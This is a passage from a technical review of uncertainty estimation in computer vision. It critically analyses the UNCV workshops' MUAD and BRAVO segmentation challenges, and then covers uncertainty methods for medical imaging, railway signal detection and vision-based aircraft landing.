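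Fluent answers can also contain invented facts. *VLADriveBench* (2026) measured how often driving models hallucinate in their written reasoning. For a pedestrian in the car's lane, the rate was 50–72% for ORION, depending on distance, and 17–19% for Alpamayo 1.5. Both Alpamayo versions tested sometimes attributed made-up actions to real vehicles, such as saying that a stopped sedan was overtaking. A tracker that measures the sedan's speed would catch this error, but a second detector that only confirms the sedan is there would not.

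Another option is to ask the model a narrow question and calibrate its answer. *Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) draws the car's planned path on the camera image and has a vision-language model estimate the probability that following it would end in a collision. Because this probability may be overconfident, the method adjusts it with conformal prediction, which usually needs representative labelled examples. Limiting missed unsafe paths requires labelled unsafe paths, which are easy to collect in a simulator but hard to collect on the road.

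## The UNCV workshops and their segmentation challenges

UNCV is a workshop, a short meeting with its own call for papers that runs alongside a conference's main programme. It has been part of five computer vision conferences since 2022. It has also set three public challenges. In each, teams label every pixel of the same street images and submit a confidence for each label. The published results, from 2023 and 2024, compare several methods described in earlier sections, using test images that the methods' developers did not choose.

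| Edition | Conference | Date | Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ECCV, Tel Aviv | 23 October 2022 | – |
| 2 | ICCV, Paris | October 2023 | MUAD |
| 3 | ECCV, Milan | 30 September 2024 | BRAVO |
| 4 | CVPR, Nashville | 11 June 2025 | BRAVO, with a new track |
| 5 | ECCV, Malmö | 8 September 2026 | – |

### Organisers, aims and topics

Andrea Pilzer of NVIDIA has helped organise all five editions. The programme guide of ECCV (2022) lists him with Yingzhen Li, Martin Trapp, Neill Campbell and Arno Solin, and gives two aims. The organisers wanted to try uncertainty methods on harder image datasets and industrial problems, because machine-learning researchers had mostly tested them on classic research datasets. They also wanted to debate how to bring uncertainty into a field that "often aims at 100% accuracy". The invited speakers were Yarin Gal and Alex Kendall, who wrote the 2017 paper on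 aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty in vision, and Sharon Yixuan Li.

UNCV's *Call for Papers* (2022) also offered $10,000, from the Future Fund's regranting programme, for the best paper on out-of-distribution (OOD) detection with ImageNet models. Each candidate paper had to include at least one model that was trained only on the standard ImageNet images and had an accuracy below 82%. This condition presumably let teams compete even if they couldn't afford the largest models.

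The committee grew to eleven in 2023. Two of the new members, Gianni Franchi and Andrei Bursuc, had helped build the dataset for that year's challenge. The 2025 committee of nine included Marcus Klasson, Tuan-Hung Vu and Fatma Güney, according to CVPR's *Uncertainty Quantification for Computer Vision* page. Ziyun Li took Klasson's place in 2026.

The workshops' topics have moved towards models that combine images with text and models that generate images. The 2022 call and UNCV's *Call for Papers* (2023) list the same twelve topics, including deep ensembles, Gaussian processes and real-time inference. In 2025 the organisers added to their statement of aims that the subject is "more crucial than ever" in the time of generative AI. *ECCV2026 workshop on uncertainty quantification* (Pilzer, 2026) lists sixteen topics. The new ones include hallucination in multimodal systems, image and video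 generation, open-vocabulary detection, conformal prediction and world models, which predict how a scene will develop.

In the 2022 list, "multi-modality" appeared beside output ambiguity and meant that one image can have several plausible answers, whereas the "multimodal" models of 2026 take images and text. Real-time inference no longer has its own entry, although the list is open-ended and doesn't exclude it. Speed remains a problem for most of the sampling methods and vision-language models that a car might use.

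A 2019 workshop on uncertainty in deep visual learning was a predecessor of UNCV. Its call for papers on EasyChair stated that most modern models could not reason robustly about the confidence of their predictions, and the announcements for every UNCV edition have made a similar criticism. Other meetings cover related topics. SAIAD grew out of research on safe AI for automated driving, UNSURE covers uncertainty in medical imaging, and TRUE-V covers trustworthy vision more broadly.

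### Workshop papers that became later methods

In 2023, UNCV accepted 14 full papers and 13 extended abstracts, on subjects from lidar odometry to wildlife cameras. Timans and colleagues first described their conformal bounding boxes there in a four-page abstract, and the full method, with a guarantee for both label and box, followed in 2024. The organisers chose four papers for talks, including the one on cDNP, a nearest-neighbour anomaly detector by Galesso, Argus and Brox.

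Another talk, by Tomáš Vojíř, Jan Šochman, Rahaf Aljundi and Jiří Matas, proposed a calibrated OOD detector built on a generic image representation. Vojíř, Šochman and Matas later entered the patch-based detector PixOOD in the 2024 challenge, and the earlier paper's title suggests that PixOOD builds directly on that work. In each case the workshop gave the work an early audience, but the same groups might well have developed the methods without it.

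### The MUAD challenge

MUAD is a synthetic dataset of driving scenes by day and night. According to *The Robust Semantic Segmentation UNCV2023 Challenge Results* (Yu, Zuo and colleagues, 2023), it has 10,413 images, with 3,420 for training, 492 for validation and 6,501 for testing. Only the test images contain rain, fog, snow or unknown objects, such as animals, stones, trains and bicycles. The organisers drew the challenge images at random from this test set and gave the teams no labels for them.

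For each image, teams submitted a map of predicted classes and a map of confidences. The organisers computed five scores but ranked teams only by the AUROC for detecting unknown objects, because they expected trade-offs between the scores. Seventy-three teams registered and submitted more than 700 results. The public ranking has 19 rows, including the organisers' baseline, a DeepLabV3+ network with softmax confidence, and another entry with exactly the same scores as the baseline.

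| Place | AUROC | AUPRC | FPR@95 | ECE | mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.952 | 0.605 | 0.172 | – | 0.489 |
| 2 | 0.952 | 0.638 | 0.150 | 0.073 | 0.512 |
| 3 | 0.915 | 0.607 | 0.223 | 0.070 | 0.534 |
| 5 | 0.851 | 0.444 | 0.398 | 0.060 | 0.645 |
| 9 | 0.834 | 0.304 | 0.309 | 0.053 | 0.382 |
| 17 (baseline) | 0.734 | 0.179 | 0.525 | 0.288 | 0.369 |
| 19 | 0.709 | 0.191 | 0.750 | 0.097 | 0.531 |

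The winner led the runner-up by 0.0001, but the runner-up did better on every other score available for both teams. Both teams came from the same laboratory at Xidian University, and both improved greatly on the baseline. Still, to catch 95% of the unknown pixels, the winning entry must also flag 17% of all other pixels, which is far too many for a car that brakes at each alarm.

### How the winning entry made its two maps

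The winning team, led by Yi Zuo, noticed that longer training raised mIoU but lowered the AUROC for unknown objects. They therefore trained separate networks for the class map and the confidence map. Both sets used SegFormer and the same two versions of Mask2Former, each with a different backbone.

For the class map, they trained all three networks for a long time on MUAD, with artificial rain, snow and darkness added to the images. At each pixel the networks vote, and if all three disagree, SegFormer's class wins. For the confidence map, they only briefly fine-tuned networks already trained on Cityscapes. SegFormer's confidence looked like a noise map but had a high AUROC. Mask2Former drew clean outlines around objects but scored lower. The team wanted SegFormer's ranking with Mask2Former's outlines, so they first merged the two Mask2Former confidences $a$ and $b$ as

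$$c = \frac{1}{1/a + 1/b}$$

and then replaced SegFormer's value with $c$ wherever $c$ was below 0.6.

The rule can't work as written if confidences are at most 1, because $c$ then never exceeds 0.5 and would replace SegFormer's value everywhere. Either the team's description omits a factor of two or their scores went above 1. With the factor of two, $c$ is the harmonic mean. Two confidences of 0.9 give 0.9, so SegFormer's value stays. Confidences of 0.9 and 0.2 give 0.33, so low confidence from one Mask2Former network is enough to mark the pixel as uncertain.

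A second rule works on whole regions. The program smooths the areas with confidence below 0.6 and divides the image into connected regions. If more than half of a region's pixels have a confidence below 0.4, the program treats the region as an unknown object and gives all its pixels the region's lowest confidence. For example, if a region has 600 pixels at 0.3, 399 at 0.5 and one at 0.05, all 1,000 get 0.05. If the region is a cow, this raises AUROC because the 399 pixels at 0.5 now rank among the least confident in the image. If it is a distant pedestrian in fog, the rule marks the whole pedestrian as unknown.

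Yu and colleagues list the winner's calibration error as "NA" because the confidences were not normalised. ECE requires values between 0 and 1, while AUROC depends only on how the confidences rank the pixels. Two other entries had the same problem, including the one in seventh place, which submitted energy scores. An energy of 12 can be used to rank a pixel but can't be compared with an accuracy of 94%. Rescaling the winner's map would have produced an ECE, but a poor one, because the region rule gives correctly labelled pixels the confidence of their lowest-confidence neighbour.

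The winner may also have had an advantage unrelated to uncertainty. Bicycles, motorcycles and trains count as unknown in MUAD, but they are labelled classes in Cityscapes, on which the winning networks trained first. The networks had therefore already learned to distinguish bicycles from people and poles. Yu and colleagues don't report results by object type, so the size of this effect is unclear. A separate score for animals and stones would have been a cleaner test.

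### Why the most accurate segmenter came fifth

The fifth-placed team, from the Autonomous University of Madrid, had an mIoU of 0.645, well above the winner's 0.489. Its calibration error was also lower than those of the two higher-ranked teams with a listed figure, but neither result affected the ranking.

To detect unknown objects, the team trained two networks to have different biases, showing each one a chosen class much more often than usual. If an object fits no class, each network should tend to predict the class it was biased towards. For example, if one network is biased towards "pole" and the other towards "person", and they give a deer those labels, the program marks the deer as unknown. But if both label it "vegetation", this rule does not flag it. That may be why the entry's FPR@95 was 0.398, more than twice the winner's.

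The last-placed entry ranked below the baseline even though it had the third-highest mIoU and a third of the baseline's calibration error. The ranking is nearly useless for choosing a model for a planner that mainly needs correct labels and well-calibrated probabilities.

### Controlled comparisons inside the MUAD entries

The entries differ in their networks, training images and rules all at once, so the ranking can't show which part of an entry mattered. Some teams reported tests of single changes, which are more informative. Quentin Bouniot and Hossein Moghaddam, in eighth place, started from the baseline and compared several sampling methods:

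| Method | AUROC | ECE | mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.734 | 0.288 | 0.369 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.740 | 0.252 | 0.376 |
| MC dropout | 0.779 | 0.138 | 0.436 |
| Ensemble with dropout | 0.820 | 0.109 | 0.455 |
| The same, with temperature scaling | 0.822 | 0.101 | 0.454 |
| The same, with a polynomial | 0.836 | 0.094 | 0.456 |

The deep ensemble barely improved on a single network, unlike in most published comparisons. MC dropout did much better, but it also raised mIoU by almost seven points, so part of its AUROC gain may come from better segmentation.

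The polynomial in the last row replaces the single temperature. The program subtracts the smallest logit at each pixel, so that all are at least zero, and turns each remaining value $z$ into

$$\frac{z}{\tau_1} + \Bigl(\frac{z}{\tau_2}\Bigr)^2 + \Bigl(\frac{z}{\tau_3}\Bigr)^3$$

The result increases with $z$, so each network still picks the same class, but large logits move further apart than small ones. The extra flexibility helped a little here.

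The ninth-placed team had the lowest calibration error, 0.053. They trained a Mask2Former network with focal loss, which gives less weight to pixels the network already classifies confidently, and then applied a temperature of 0.5 to the class scores. A temperature this low suggests the loss had left the network underconfident.

Zhitong Gao and Xuming He, who placed seventh, adjusted for the weather before looking for objects. Their program compares the average features of a test image with those of the training images. The more they differ, the more it uses the test image's own average and spread, instead of the training values, to normalise the network's features. The ATTA detector uses the same idea.

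### BRAVO and its index

For the 2024 challenge, the organisers switched from a simulated world to mostly real photographs and edited versions of them. Vu, Valle and colleagues (2024), in *The BRAVO Semantic Segmentation Challenge Results in UNCV2024*, list six test subsets:

| Subset | Source | What makes it difficult |
|---|---|---|
| ACDC | Real photographs | Fog, night, rain and snow |
| SegmentMeIfYouCan | Real photographs | Unknown objects |
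| Raindrops | 500 edited Cityscapes images | Artificial drops on the lens |
| Objects | 656 edited Cityscapes images | 26 kinds of inserted object |
| Flare | 308 edited Cityscapes images | Artificial light flares |
| Out of context | 329 edited Cityscapes images | Random backgrounds for road and pavement |

In the first track, teams could train only on Cityscapes. In the second, they could combine up to seven driving datasets, including some from simulators. The rules banned teams from using generative models to produce extra training images and required them to make their models and code accessible.

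In the challenge, as in MUAD, each pixel gets one class and one confidence value. That value should be low where a familiar object is misclassified and everywhere on unknown objects, so the same value is used for failure detection, calibration and OOD detection.

The semantic score covers familiar objects and combines six measures: mIoU, ECE, AUROC, FPR@95 and two areas under precision-recall curves, one for finding correct pixels and one for finding errors. The OOD score combines AUROC, FPR@95 and AUPRC for finding unknown objects. ECE and FPR@95 enter as one minus their value, so that higher is always better. Both scores are harmonic means, and the BRAVO index is the harmonic mean of the semantic score $S$ and the OOD score $O$:

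$$\text{index} = \frac{2SO}{S+O}$$

The index is a harmonic mean, which stays close to the lower of its two values, so a team can't make up for poor detection of unknown objects with a good class map. The winning entry had scores of 69.8 and 88.1, which give $2 \times 69.8 \times 88.1 / 157.9 = 77.9$. PhyFea, which retrains a segmentation network to avoid physically impossible layouts, had 66.3 and 22.5. Its index is 33.6, compared with an ordinary average of 44.4, and is below all three of the organisers' baselines in that track.

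| Entry | Track | Index | Semantic score | OOD score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 with a linear layer | 1 | 77.9 | 69.8 | 88.1 |
| PixOOD | 1 | 61.2 | 58.7 | 64.0 |
| McGill ensemble | 1 | 61.1 | 64.3 | 58.2 |
| PhyFea | 1 | 33.6 | 66.3 | 22.5 |
| InternImage with clustering | 2 | 62.6 | 69.3 | 57.1 |
| PixOOD | 2 | 60.8 | 52.3 | 72.7 |
| McGill ensemble | 2 | 58.8 | 64.5 | 54.0 |

The challenge attracted nearly 100 submissions, but the report's results come from only five teams.

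### A linear layer against Mask2Former

The winners of the first track, Kerssies, de Geus and Dubbelman, attached a single linear layer to DINOv2 and fine-tuned the whole network on Cityscapes (*First Place Solution to the ECCV 2024 BRAVO Challenge*, 2024). The layer turns the features of each image patch into nineteen logits, which are then upsampled to full resolution. They used ordinary softmax confidence. They expected a more complex decoder to add little and to risk overfitting to Cityscapes.

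They tested this with the largest DINOv2 model, changing only the decoder:

| Decoder | Index | Semantic score | OOD score | mIoU | ECE | FPR@95, unknown objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear layer | 76.1 | 70.0 | 83.4 | 77.6% | 1.8% | 15.3% |
| Mask2Former | 64.5 | 49.7 | 92.1 | 78.2% | 5.0% | 4.5% |

A linear decoder beat more sophisticated ones on the index by a margin that Vu and colleagues found surprising. But Mask2Former was slightly more accurate, and at the threshold that catches 95% of unknown pixels, it flagged fewer than a third as many familiar ones. Kerssies and colleagues suggest that predicting separate masks makes it easier to identify pixels that belong to no known class. On these results, Mask2Former is the better choice for a designer who needs only a detector for unknown objects.

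The pre-training mattered more than the decoder or the size. A small DINOv2 model reached 69.9, while a network of the same size pre-trained on the standard ImageNet images reached 54.1, with most of the difference in the OOD score. This is good evidence for DINOv2's features, but it can't separate the effect of more images from that of a different training method. The gain from larger models stopped at the large model, with an index of 75.5 for the base model, 77.2 for the large one and 76.1 for the giant one. U-SEG, the later comparison by Smith and Ferrie, found no consistent lead for DINOv2 with a Mask2Former decoder.

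Vu and colleagues report that the winner led the next team by 16.7 points. Kerssies and colleagues put the margin at 10.1 because they include another PixOOD entry, which scored 67.8. Each of that entry's six subset scores matches the score of one of two other PixOOD versions. On the two subsets that contain unknown objects, it matches the version with the higher OOD score, and on the other four it matches the version with the higher semantic score. The entry therefore seems to switch models according to the subset an image comes from, which is information a car on the road would not have.

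### What pulls the semantic score up or down

The semantic score depends heavily on the precision-recall area for finding errors, which is the lowest of the six numbers for most entries. Averaged over the subsets, the winner had 40.0 on this measure and 76.7 on mIoU. Five more points of precision-recall area would raise its semantic score by about 2.4, while five more points of mIoU would raise it by 0.7.

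This measure is awkward because it tends to be higher for worse models. A random ranking gets a score equal to the share of pixels that are wrong, so a network that makes more mistakes starts higher. The small ImageNet model scored 54.7 on this measure with an mIoU of 44.9%, while DINOv2 with Mask2Former scored 23.2 with an mIoU of 78.2%. Largely as a result, the ImageNet model has a semantic score of 62.8 against Mask2Former's 49.7, although it segments far worse. Kerssies and colleagues note that rare errors may simply be harder to find. Jaeger and colleagues raised the same objection to failure-detection scores in general two years before the challenge.

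The ensemble by Smith and Ferrie of McGill University shows that poor calibration had comparatively little effect on an entry's standing. It averaged three networks and came within a tenth of a point of second place despite an ECE of 52.7%. Its confidences separated correct from incorrect predictions very well, with the lowest FPR@95 for failure detection of any entry, but they were far too low as probabilities.

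The high calibration error may come from applying softmax twice. Mask2Former's class scores already lie roughly between 0 and 1. If the top class has a score of 1 and the other eighteen have 0, softmax turns the top score into $e/(e+18)$, or 0.13. Averaging the top scores of two such networks and an ordinary one, whose top score is nearly 1, gives about 0.42. With 95% of pixels correct, the calibration error would be 0.53, almost exactly the reported figure. The same calculation for the two-network ensemble gives 0.38, and the reported figure is 0.386. If this explanation is right, a small change to the code would have removed most of the calibration error.

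The ensemble's members also show how strongly the index rewards balance between the semantic and OOD scores. HMSA, the more accurate network, scored 70.6 on semantics but 24.2 on OOD, for an index of 36.0. A Mask2Former baseline scored 27.7 and 59.2, for an index of 37.7. Averaging networks of both kinds raised the index to 61.1.

### Two scores that move independently

Across the submissions, Vu and colleagues found a correlation of −0.05 between the semantic and OOD scores, so an entry's performance on familiar objects did not predict its performance on unknown ones. Many of the submissions are variants of the same few models, so the figure could easily change with other entrants. Still, the lack of correlation is consistent with the decoder comparison, where one change raised the OOD score by nearly nine points and lowered the semantic score by twenty.

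Entries that did well in real rain also did well in real snow (correlation 0.97), with artificial flare (0.94) and with random backgrounds (0.94). The correlation between real rain and artificial raindrops was somewhat lower (0.80). Scores on real photographs of unknown objects had almost no correlation with scores in fog, rain or snow. Edited images may therefore be a cheap way to rank models for bad weather, but weather tests cannot replace a test with unknown objects.

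### The missing benefit of more training data

The second track, with up to seven training datasets, gave no better results than training on Cityscapes alone. Vu and colleagues call this the most surprising collective finding. The best index in the second track was 62.6, against 77.9 in the first.

However, this compares different models, since the DINOv2 team did not enter the second track. The two teams that entered both tracks allow a closer comparison, and their results are mixed. PixOOD's listed index fell from 61.2 to 60.8, but the team used a different version in each track. The version from the second track, trained only on Cityscapes, had reached 59.4. Adding a sample of BDD100K raised its semantic score from 46.1 to 52.3 and lowered its OOD score from 83.5 to 72.7. The team also used smaller image crops for the combined training, so the two versions differ in more than their training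 data.

Smith and Ferrie trained a separate copy of HMSA on each of the seven datasets and averaged the copies. This raised the index from 36.0 for HMSA alone to 40.6, and adding two Mask2Former networks raised it to 58.8. In their tests, adding a second kind of network therefore helped more than adding six datasets. None of the teams reported training one strong model on Cityscapes and then on all the datasets, which is the experiment needed to support the surprising conclusion.

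### BRAVO in 2025

UNCV's *BRAVO Challenge* (2025) kept the six subsets and both tracks and added a third track, in which teams could train only on synthetic images. The new track tests whether a model trained in simulation works on real streets, which MUAD could not show because it used simulated images for both training and testing. If such models work, they would also save money, since a simulator labels every pixel for free and can place any object on the road.

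The submission server opened on 1 May 2025, five weeks before the first deadline. The organisers planned a session at the CVPR workshop on 11 June and a second round that would finish at ICCV later that year, on a date not yet set. A web search found no challenge results from either round, though the organisers may have posted some on the challenge server or in its code repository.

### How far to trust the rankings

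The challenges gave all teams the same images and scoring program, which removes many of the discrepancies between separately published results. This makes it easier to see when a simple method can compete. Before 2024, few people would have predicted that fine-tuned DINOv2 with softmax confidence would beat specialised detectors on a combined score. Its lead of ten points or more is too large to be due to chance in one training run.

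Small differences in score are much less trustworthy. Each entry has only one value per score, with no range from repeated training. MUAD's teams submitted about ten results each on average, if all of them took part, and could see how their scores changed. They also had the unlabelled test images, which the runner-up analysed to choose the kinds of weather to add in training. A lead of 0.0001 is therefore meaningless. In BRAVO, four of the six subsets come from Cityscapes validation images, whose original labels are public, so developers could have tuned their models on images closely related to the test images.

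The rankings also depend on the choice of score. MUAD's first five places would have changed if the organisers had ranked by mIoU, and BRAVO's Mask2Former variant would have beaten the winner on the OOD score alone. Neither challenge ranked entries by running time or memory, and the winning MUAD entry needs several large networks, which would be difficult to run in a car at the camera's frame rate. The challenges also didn't test whether a planner made better decisions with the submitted confidences.

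That last omission matters because it concerns one of the series' own aims. In 2022 the organisers of the ECCV workshop on Uncertainty Quantification for Computer Vision asked for metrics that reflect the real-world need for uncertainty in downstream tasks, and UNCV (2024) repeated the request. The BRAVO index is stricter than mIoU because an entry has to do well on both familiar and unknown objects, but it does not take braking decisions into account.

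The workshops have made more progress towards their aim of harder test data. Their two challenges combined bad weather, unknown objects and confidence scores, whereas an earlier public challenge on the ACDC weather images had left out unknown objects. The workshops' effect on which models people use is less clear. Several road-anomaly papers from 2025 build on DINOv2, as the BRAVO winners did, but the challenge confirmed an existing trend. Kerssies and colleagues had chosen DINOv2 because earlier studies showed that it worked well on unfamiliar street scenes.

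The workshops have had close ties to industry throughout. Pilzer works at NVIDIA, and Bursuc and Vu are at valeo.ai, the research laboratory of a large car-parts supplier. Ideas from the workshops could reach products through them without any public record. But neither challenge report mentions a vehicle or product that changed because of the results, so only the influence on research papers can be documented.

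## Medical imaging, rail and aviation

A hospital can hold back a doubtful scan until a doctor has looked at it, so a ranking of cases by uncertainty is often enough. A train or an aircraft keeps moving during a handover, though the train may have a driver in the cab and the aircraft has other instruments running. With less time available, a landing system needs an error bound in metres that holds at that moment.

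### Referring doubtful cases to a clinician

In referral, a program ranks images by uncertainty and sends the most uncertain ones to a clinician. This is the rejection step behind a risk-coverage curve. *UQMIA*, a tutorial on uncertainty in medical imaging (Gheiji, Elyassirad and colleagues, 2026), lists a second reading, more imaging and a confirmatory test as possible next steps, but a mistake made with low uncertainty does not trigger any of them.

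Researchers have tested referral since at least 2017 on photographs of the retina, which screening programmes use to find eye damage from diabetes. They typically report accuracy on the images that are not referred, at several referral rates. Suppose a model gets 100 of 1,000 images wrong, and the 200 images it is least certain about include 60 of those errors. Referring those 200 images leaves 40 errors among 800, so accuracy rises from 90% to 95%. Referring 200 random images would leave accuracy at about 90%.

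The 95% accuracy excludes the referred images, which are probably hard for people too. If the clinician gets 15% of them wrong, that adds 30 errors, and the whole service is 93% accurate. Evaluating a model at a fixed referral rate also hides how that rate could change between hospitals, because a clinic has to choose its uncertainty threshold in advance. If another hospital's scanner produces noisier images, a threshold that referred 20% of cases at the first hospital might refer 60% at the second.

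### When experts disagree

In medical segmentation, several experts can outline the same tumour, and the share who include a pixel estimates the probability that an expert would include it. If three of four experts include the pixel, the estimate is 0.75 and the entropy is 0.56 nats. Researchers can compare the experts' disagreement with a model's estimate of aleatoric uncertainty, as Kahl and colleagues did with lung nodules.

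Four experts are a small sample, though. If 90% of experts would include a pixel, all four will agree about two times in three, and the measured ambiguity will then be zero. Averaging over many pixels helps, but less than it would if the pixels were independent, because one expert who draws wide outlines will disagree with the others along a whole border. Experts can also make the same mistake, in which case the measured ambiguity is low even though the label is wrong.

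The QU-BraTS score, from a brain-tumour segmentation challenge, tests something else: whether uncertainty can filter out wrong voxels (the three-dimensional equivalent of pixels) without discarding right ones. Each voxel gets an uncertainty from 0 to 100. At a threshold $\tau$, the program removes every voxel above it and computes the Dice overlap $D$ on the rest, the share $F_T$ of correctly labelled tumour voxels it removed, and the share $F_B$ of correctly labelled background voxels it removed. The score averages three quantities over all thresholds:

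$$\text{score} = \tfrac{1}{3}\bigl(\bar D + (1-\bar F_T) + (1-\bar F_B)\bigr)$$

Suppose a model finds 900 of 1,000 tumour voxels, misses 100 and wrongly marks another 100. At one threshold, ignoring the background term, three filters would compare like this:

| Filter | Wrong voxels removed | Right tumour voxels removed | Dice | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 200 | 0 of 900 | 0.900 | 0.967 |
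| Selective | 160 of 200 | 45 of 900 | 0.977 | 0.976 |
| Indiscriminate | 200 of 200 | 450 of 900 | 1.000 | 0.833 |

The indiscriminate filter has perfect Dice but the worst score, as intended. The selective filter, however, scores less than a point higher than no filtering. A good segmentation with no useful uncertainty estimate can therefore score well, so a fair comparison should include the no-filtering baseline.

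### Adult training data and infant hearts

In *VIDS-Seg*, Fischer and Özkan Elsen (2026) tested whether uncertainty still indicates errors when patients differ from those in the training data. They trained networks to outline the heart's left ventricle in ultrasound recordings of adults, then tested them on 5,796 images of children. The Dice score was above 0.90 for children aged one and over, but with every method it fell to about 0.84 or 0.85 for infants.

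VIDS-Seg freezes a trained segmentation network and replaces the fixed weights of its last layer with a Gaussian distribution. A small second network sets the distribution's mean and spread from summaries of the training images and the new image, so an unfamiliar heart can widen the spread. To imitate unfamiliar patients during training, Fischer and Özkan Elsen drew 40 random samples of 32 adult images, expecting some samples to be unrepresentative by chance. No sample contains an infant's heart, so it isn't obvious that this training should work for infants.

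Each method's score was the correlation between its uncertainty map and its error map. PHiSeg is an older method designed to model ambiguity in annotations.

| Method | Older children | Infants | Infants, after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| VIDS-Seg | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.62 |
| Ensemble of ten networks | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.54 |
| PHiSeg | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.33 |

VIDS-Seg did best throughout, though temperature scaling fitted on adults was enough to raise the ensemble above unscaled VIDS-Seg on infants. The correlation measures only where the uncertainty lies within an image, so halving every uncertainty value on the infant images would leave it unchanged. Fischer and Özkan Elsen propose alerting a clinician when uncertainty exceeds a threshold, but a high correlation doesn't show that uncertainty on infant images would exceed it.

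They also calculated the ejection fraction, the share of blood that the ventricle pumps out with each beat, and used it to detect infants with one below 50%. The AUROC was 0.94 for VIDS-Seg, 0.90 for the ensemble and 0.81 for PHiSeg. These results use the average of the sampled volume estimates rather than the uncertainty maps, so they are weak evidence that better uncertainty estimates improve diagnosis. They also rest on about 150 hearts, because the 304 infant images include two from each recording. All of this used stored recordings. Fischer and Özkan Elsen call a prospective evaluation with clinical partners the ultimate test.

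### Railway signals

High-speed lines show signals inside the cab, but equipping a whole network this way would cost too much. Drivers on secondary lines still have to read trackside signals, and a camera could help them. In *Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Detection of Railway Signals* (2023), Andéol, Fel and colleagues enlarged a detector's bounding boxes until they met a preset probability of success. Their follow-up, *Confident Object Detection via Conformal Prediction and Conformal Risk Control* (2023), compared several conformal methods on 3,414 images from videos of 41 French railway lines.

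The follow-up offers a guarantee either for whole boxes or, with conformal risk control, for the average share of a signal's pixels covered. The whole-box guarantee seems better suited to the next step, in which another program reads the signal, because even a few missing pixels might include the lit lamp.

How much a box grows depends on the type of margin. An additive margin of 10 pixels per side turns a distant signal of 10 by 30 pixels into a box of 30 by 50, five times the area. A nearby signal of 60 by 180 pixels grows by only 48%. A multiplicative margin of 10% per side enlarges both by 44%, but gives the distant signal only one extra pixel on the left and right. A large box may also include the signal for the neighbouring track.

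As with other conformal boxes, the guarantee doesn't cover signals that the detector missed. This limit is more serious here because the dataset probably understates how often signals go unnoticed. Andéol and colleagues ran an existing detector over the videos, with a low threshold, and kept the frames in which it reported something. People then labelled every visible signal in those frames, but if the detector had missed a signal entirely, the frame would usually have been left out.

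### Boxes around runways

A camera-based landing system first finds the runway and crops the image around it. It then locates known points on the runway, usually its four corners, and calculates the aircraft's position from them. If the crop cuts off a corner, the later steps may fail. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues, 2025) applies the same kind of margins to two YOLO detectors.

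The target was for the boxes to contain the whole runway in 70% of cases. Measured coverage was between 73.9% and 77.1%, with margins averaging 7 to 12 pixels per side. The boxes averaged about 190 to 200 pixels across, and their sides grew by a modest 11% to 16%.

Without the margins, the detectors' boxes almost never contained the whole runway. One detector scored 96.9 on standard mAP but only 0.8 when a correct box also had to enclose the runway completely. Even an accurate detector can score this low, because a box fails if any of its edges falls inside the true one. If each edge is equally likely to fall inside or outside, and the edges are independent, only one box in 16 encloses the runway. Each failure also counts twice, as a false alarm and as a miss. With margins, the stricter score rose to between 53 and 57.

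A box that cuts off part of the runway a quarter of the time is still far from adequate for landing, and a stricter target needs much more data. With a separate threshold for each edge, a failure rate of one in a million requires about four million calibration runways. Zouzou and colleagues had 2,315 real and synthetic test images and used a fifth of them for these experiments. Aviation researchers therefore also use methods that reach very low failure rates by assuming that the errors follow a particular distribution.

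### Checking the corners against one another

*Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025) adapts a check that satellite navigation receivers use to detect a faulty satellite. A neural network predicts a position and a standard deviation for each runway corner, and a solver finds the aircraft position and orientation that best fit these predictions. The program projects the real corners into the image from that viewpoint and adds up the squared differences between the projected and predicted corners, measured in standard deviations.

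The runway's four corners give eight coordinates, and the aircraft's position and orientation have six unknowns, so two degrees of freedom are left for the check. If the predicted errors are right, the sum exceeds 13.8 in one image in a thousand. In one example, the network placed the far end of the runway 184 metres too close. No viewpoint could fit both ends, so the sum was far too large. When Valentin and colleagues introduced errors of this size across their validation images, the check clearly separated the altered predictions from normal ones.

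The false-alarm rate depends on calibration. The network was slightly overconfident, and its standard deviations needed to be about 20% larger. Without that correction, the sum is 1.44 times too large, and false alarms rise from one to about eight per thousand images. If images arrive at 30 a second and are treated as independent, there is a false alarm every four seconds instead of every 33.

Valentin and colleagues acknowledge that the check cannot detect perfectly correlated errors. For example, if the network locks on to a parallel runway of the same size, the corners fit together perfectly, but the calculated position is wrong by the distance between the runways.

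### A bound on the position error

Passing the check doesn't tell a pilot how wrong the position could still be. Beyer Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues (2026), in *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation*, calculate a protection level, which is a bound on the error that should hold even if the check has missed a fault:

$$\text{protection level} = k\sigma + \lambda g$$

The first term, $k\sigma$, covers ordinary noise, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the position along one axis and $k$ depends on the risk the operator accepts. The second term, $\lambda g$, covers a missed fault, where $\lambda$ is the size of inconsistency that the check would miss only with an acceptably small probability and $g$ is the worst position error per unit of inconsistency. With $k = 5$, $\sigma = 0.5$ metres, $\lambda = 7$ and $g = 0.6$ metres, the bound is 6.7 metres.

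The system compares this bound with an alert limit, the largest error that is safe for the operation. If the limit is 10 metres, the aircraft can use the camera. Both terms in the bound are proportional to the noise in the corner positions, so if haze doubles that noise, the bound doubles to 13.4 metres. The system then marks the camera as unavailable, and the aircraft relies on other instruments.

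The bound depends on a fault probability that nobody has measured. Satellite operators have historical records of faults, but no such records exist for neural networks that locate runway corners. Beyer Bruvik and colleagues assume that each corner fails independently with the same probability. If that probability is one in 1,000 and the risk budget for faults is 0.5 in a million, the check is allowed to miss only one fault in 8,000. If an engineer assumes one in 100,000, the check is allowed to miss one in 80, and the bound shrinks although the network is no better. With four corners and six unknowns, the method also covers only one faulty corner at a time.

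The Gaussian assumption matters just as much. An error beyond five standard deviations occurs about once in 1.7 million cases under a Gaussian distribution, but about once in 750 under a Student-t distribution with five degrees of freedom, which has heavier tails. In *From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions*, Klushyn, Rivero Sesma and colleagues (2026) found that a Student-t distribution fitted the errors better than a Gaussian on ordinary photographs of people. The Gaussian fitted well on Airbus's landing images, but a plot of coverage at ordinary confidence levels can't confirm that the fit holds for errors as rare as one in a million.

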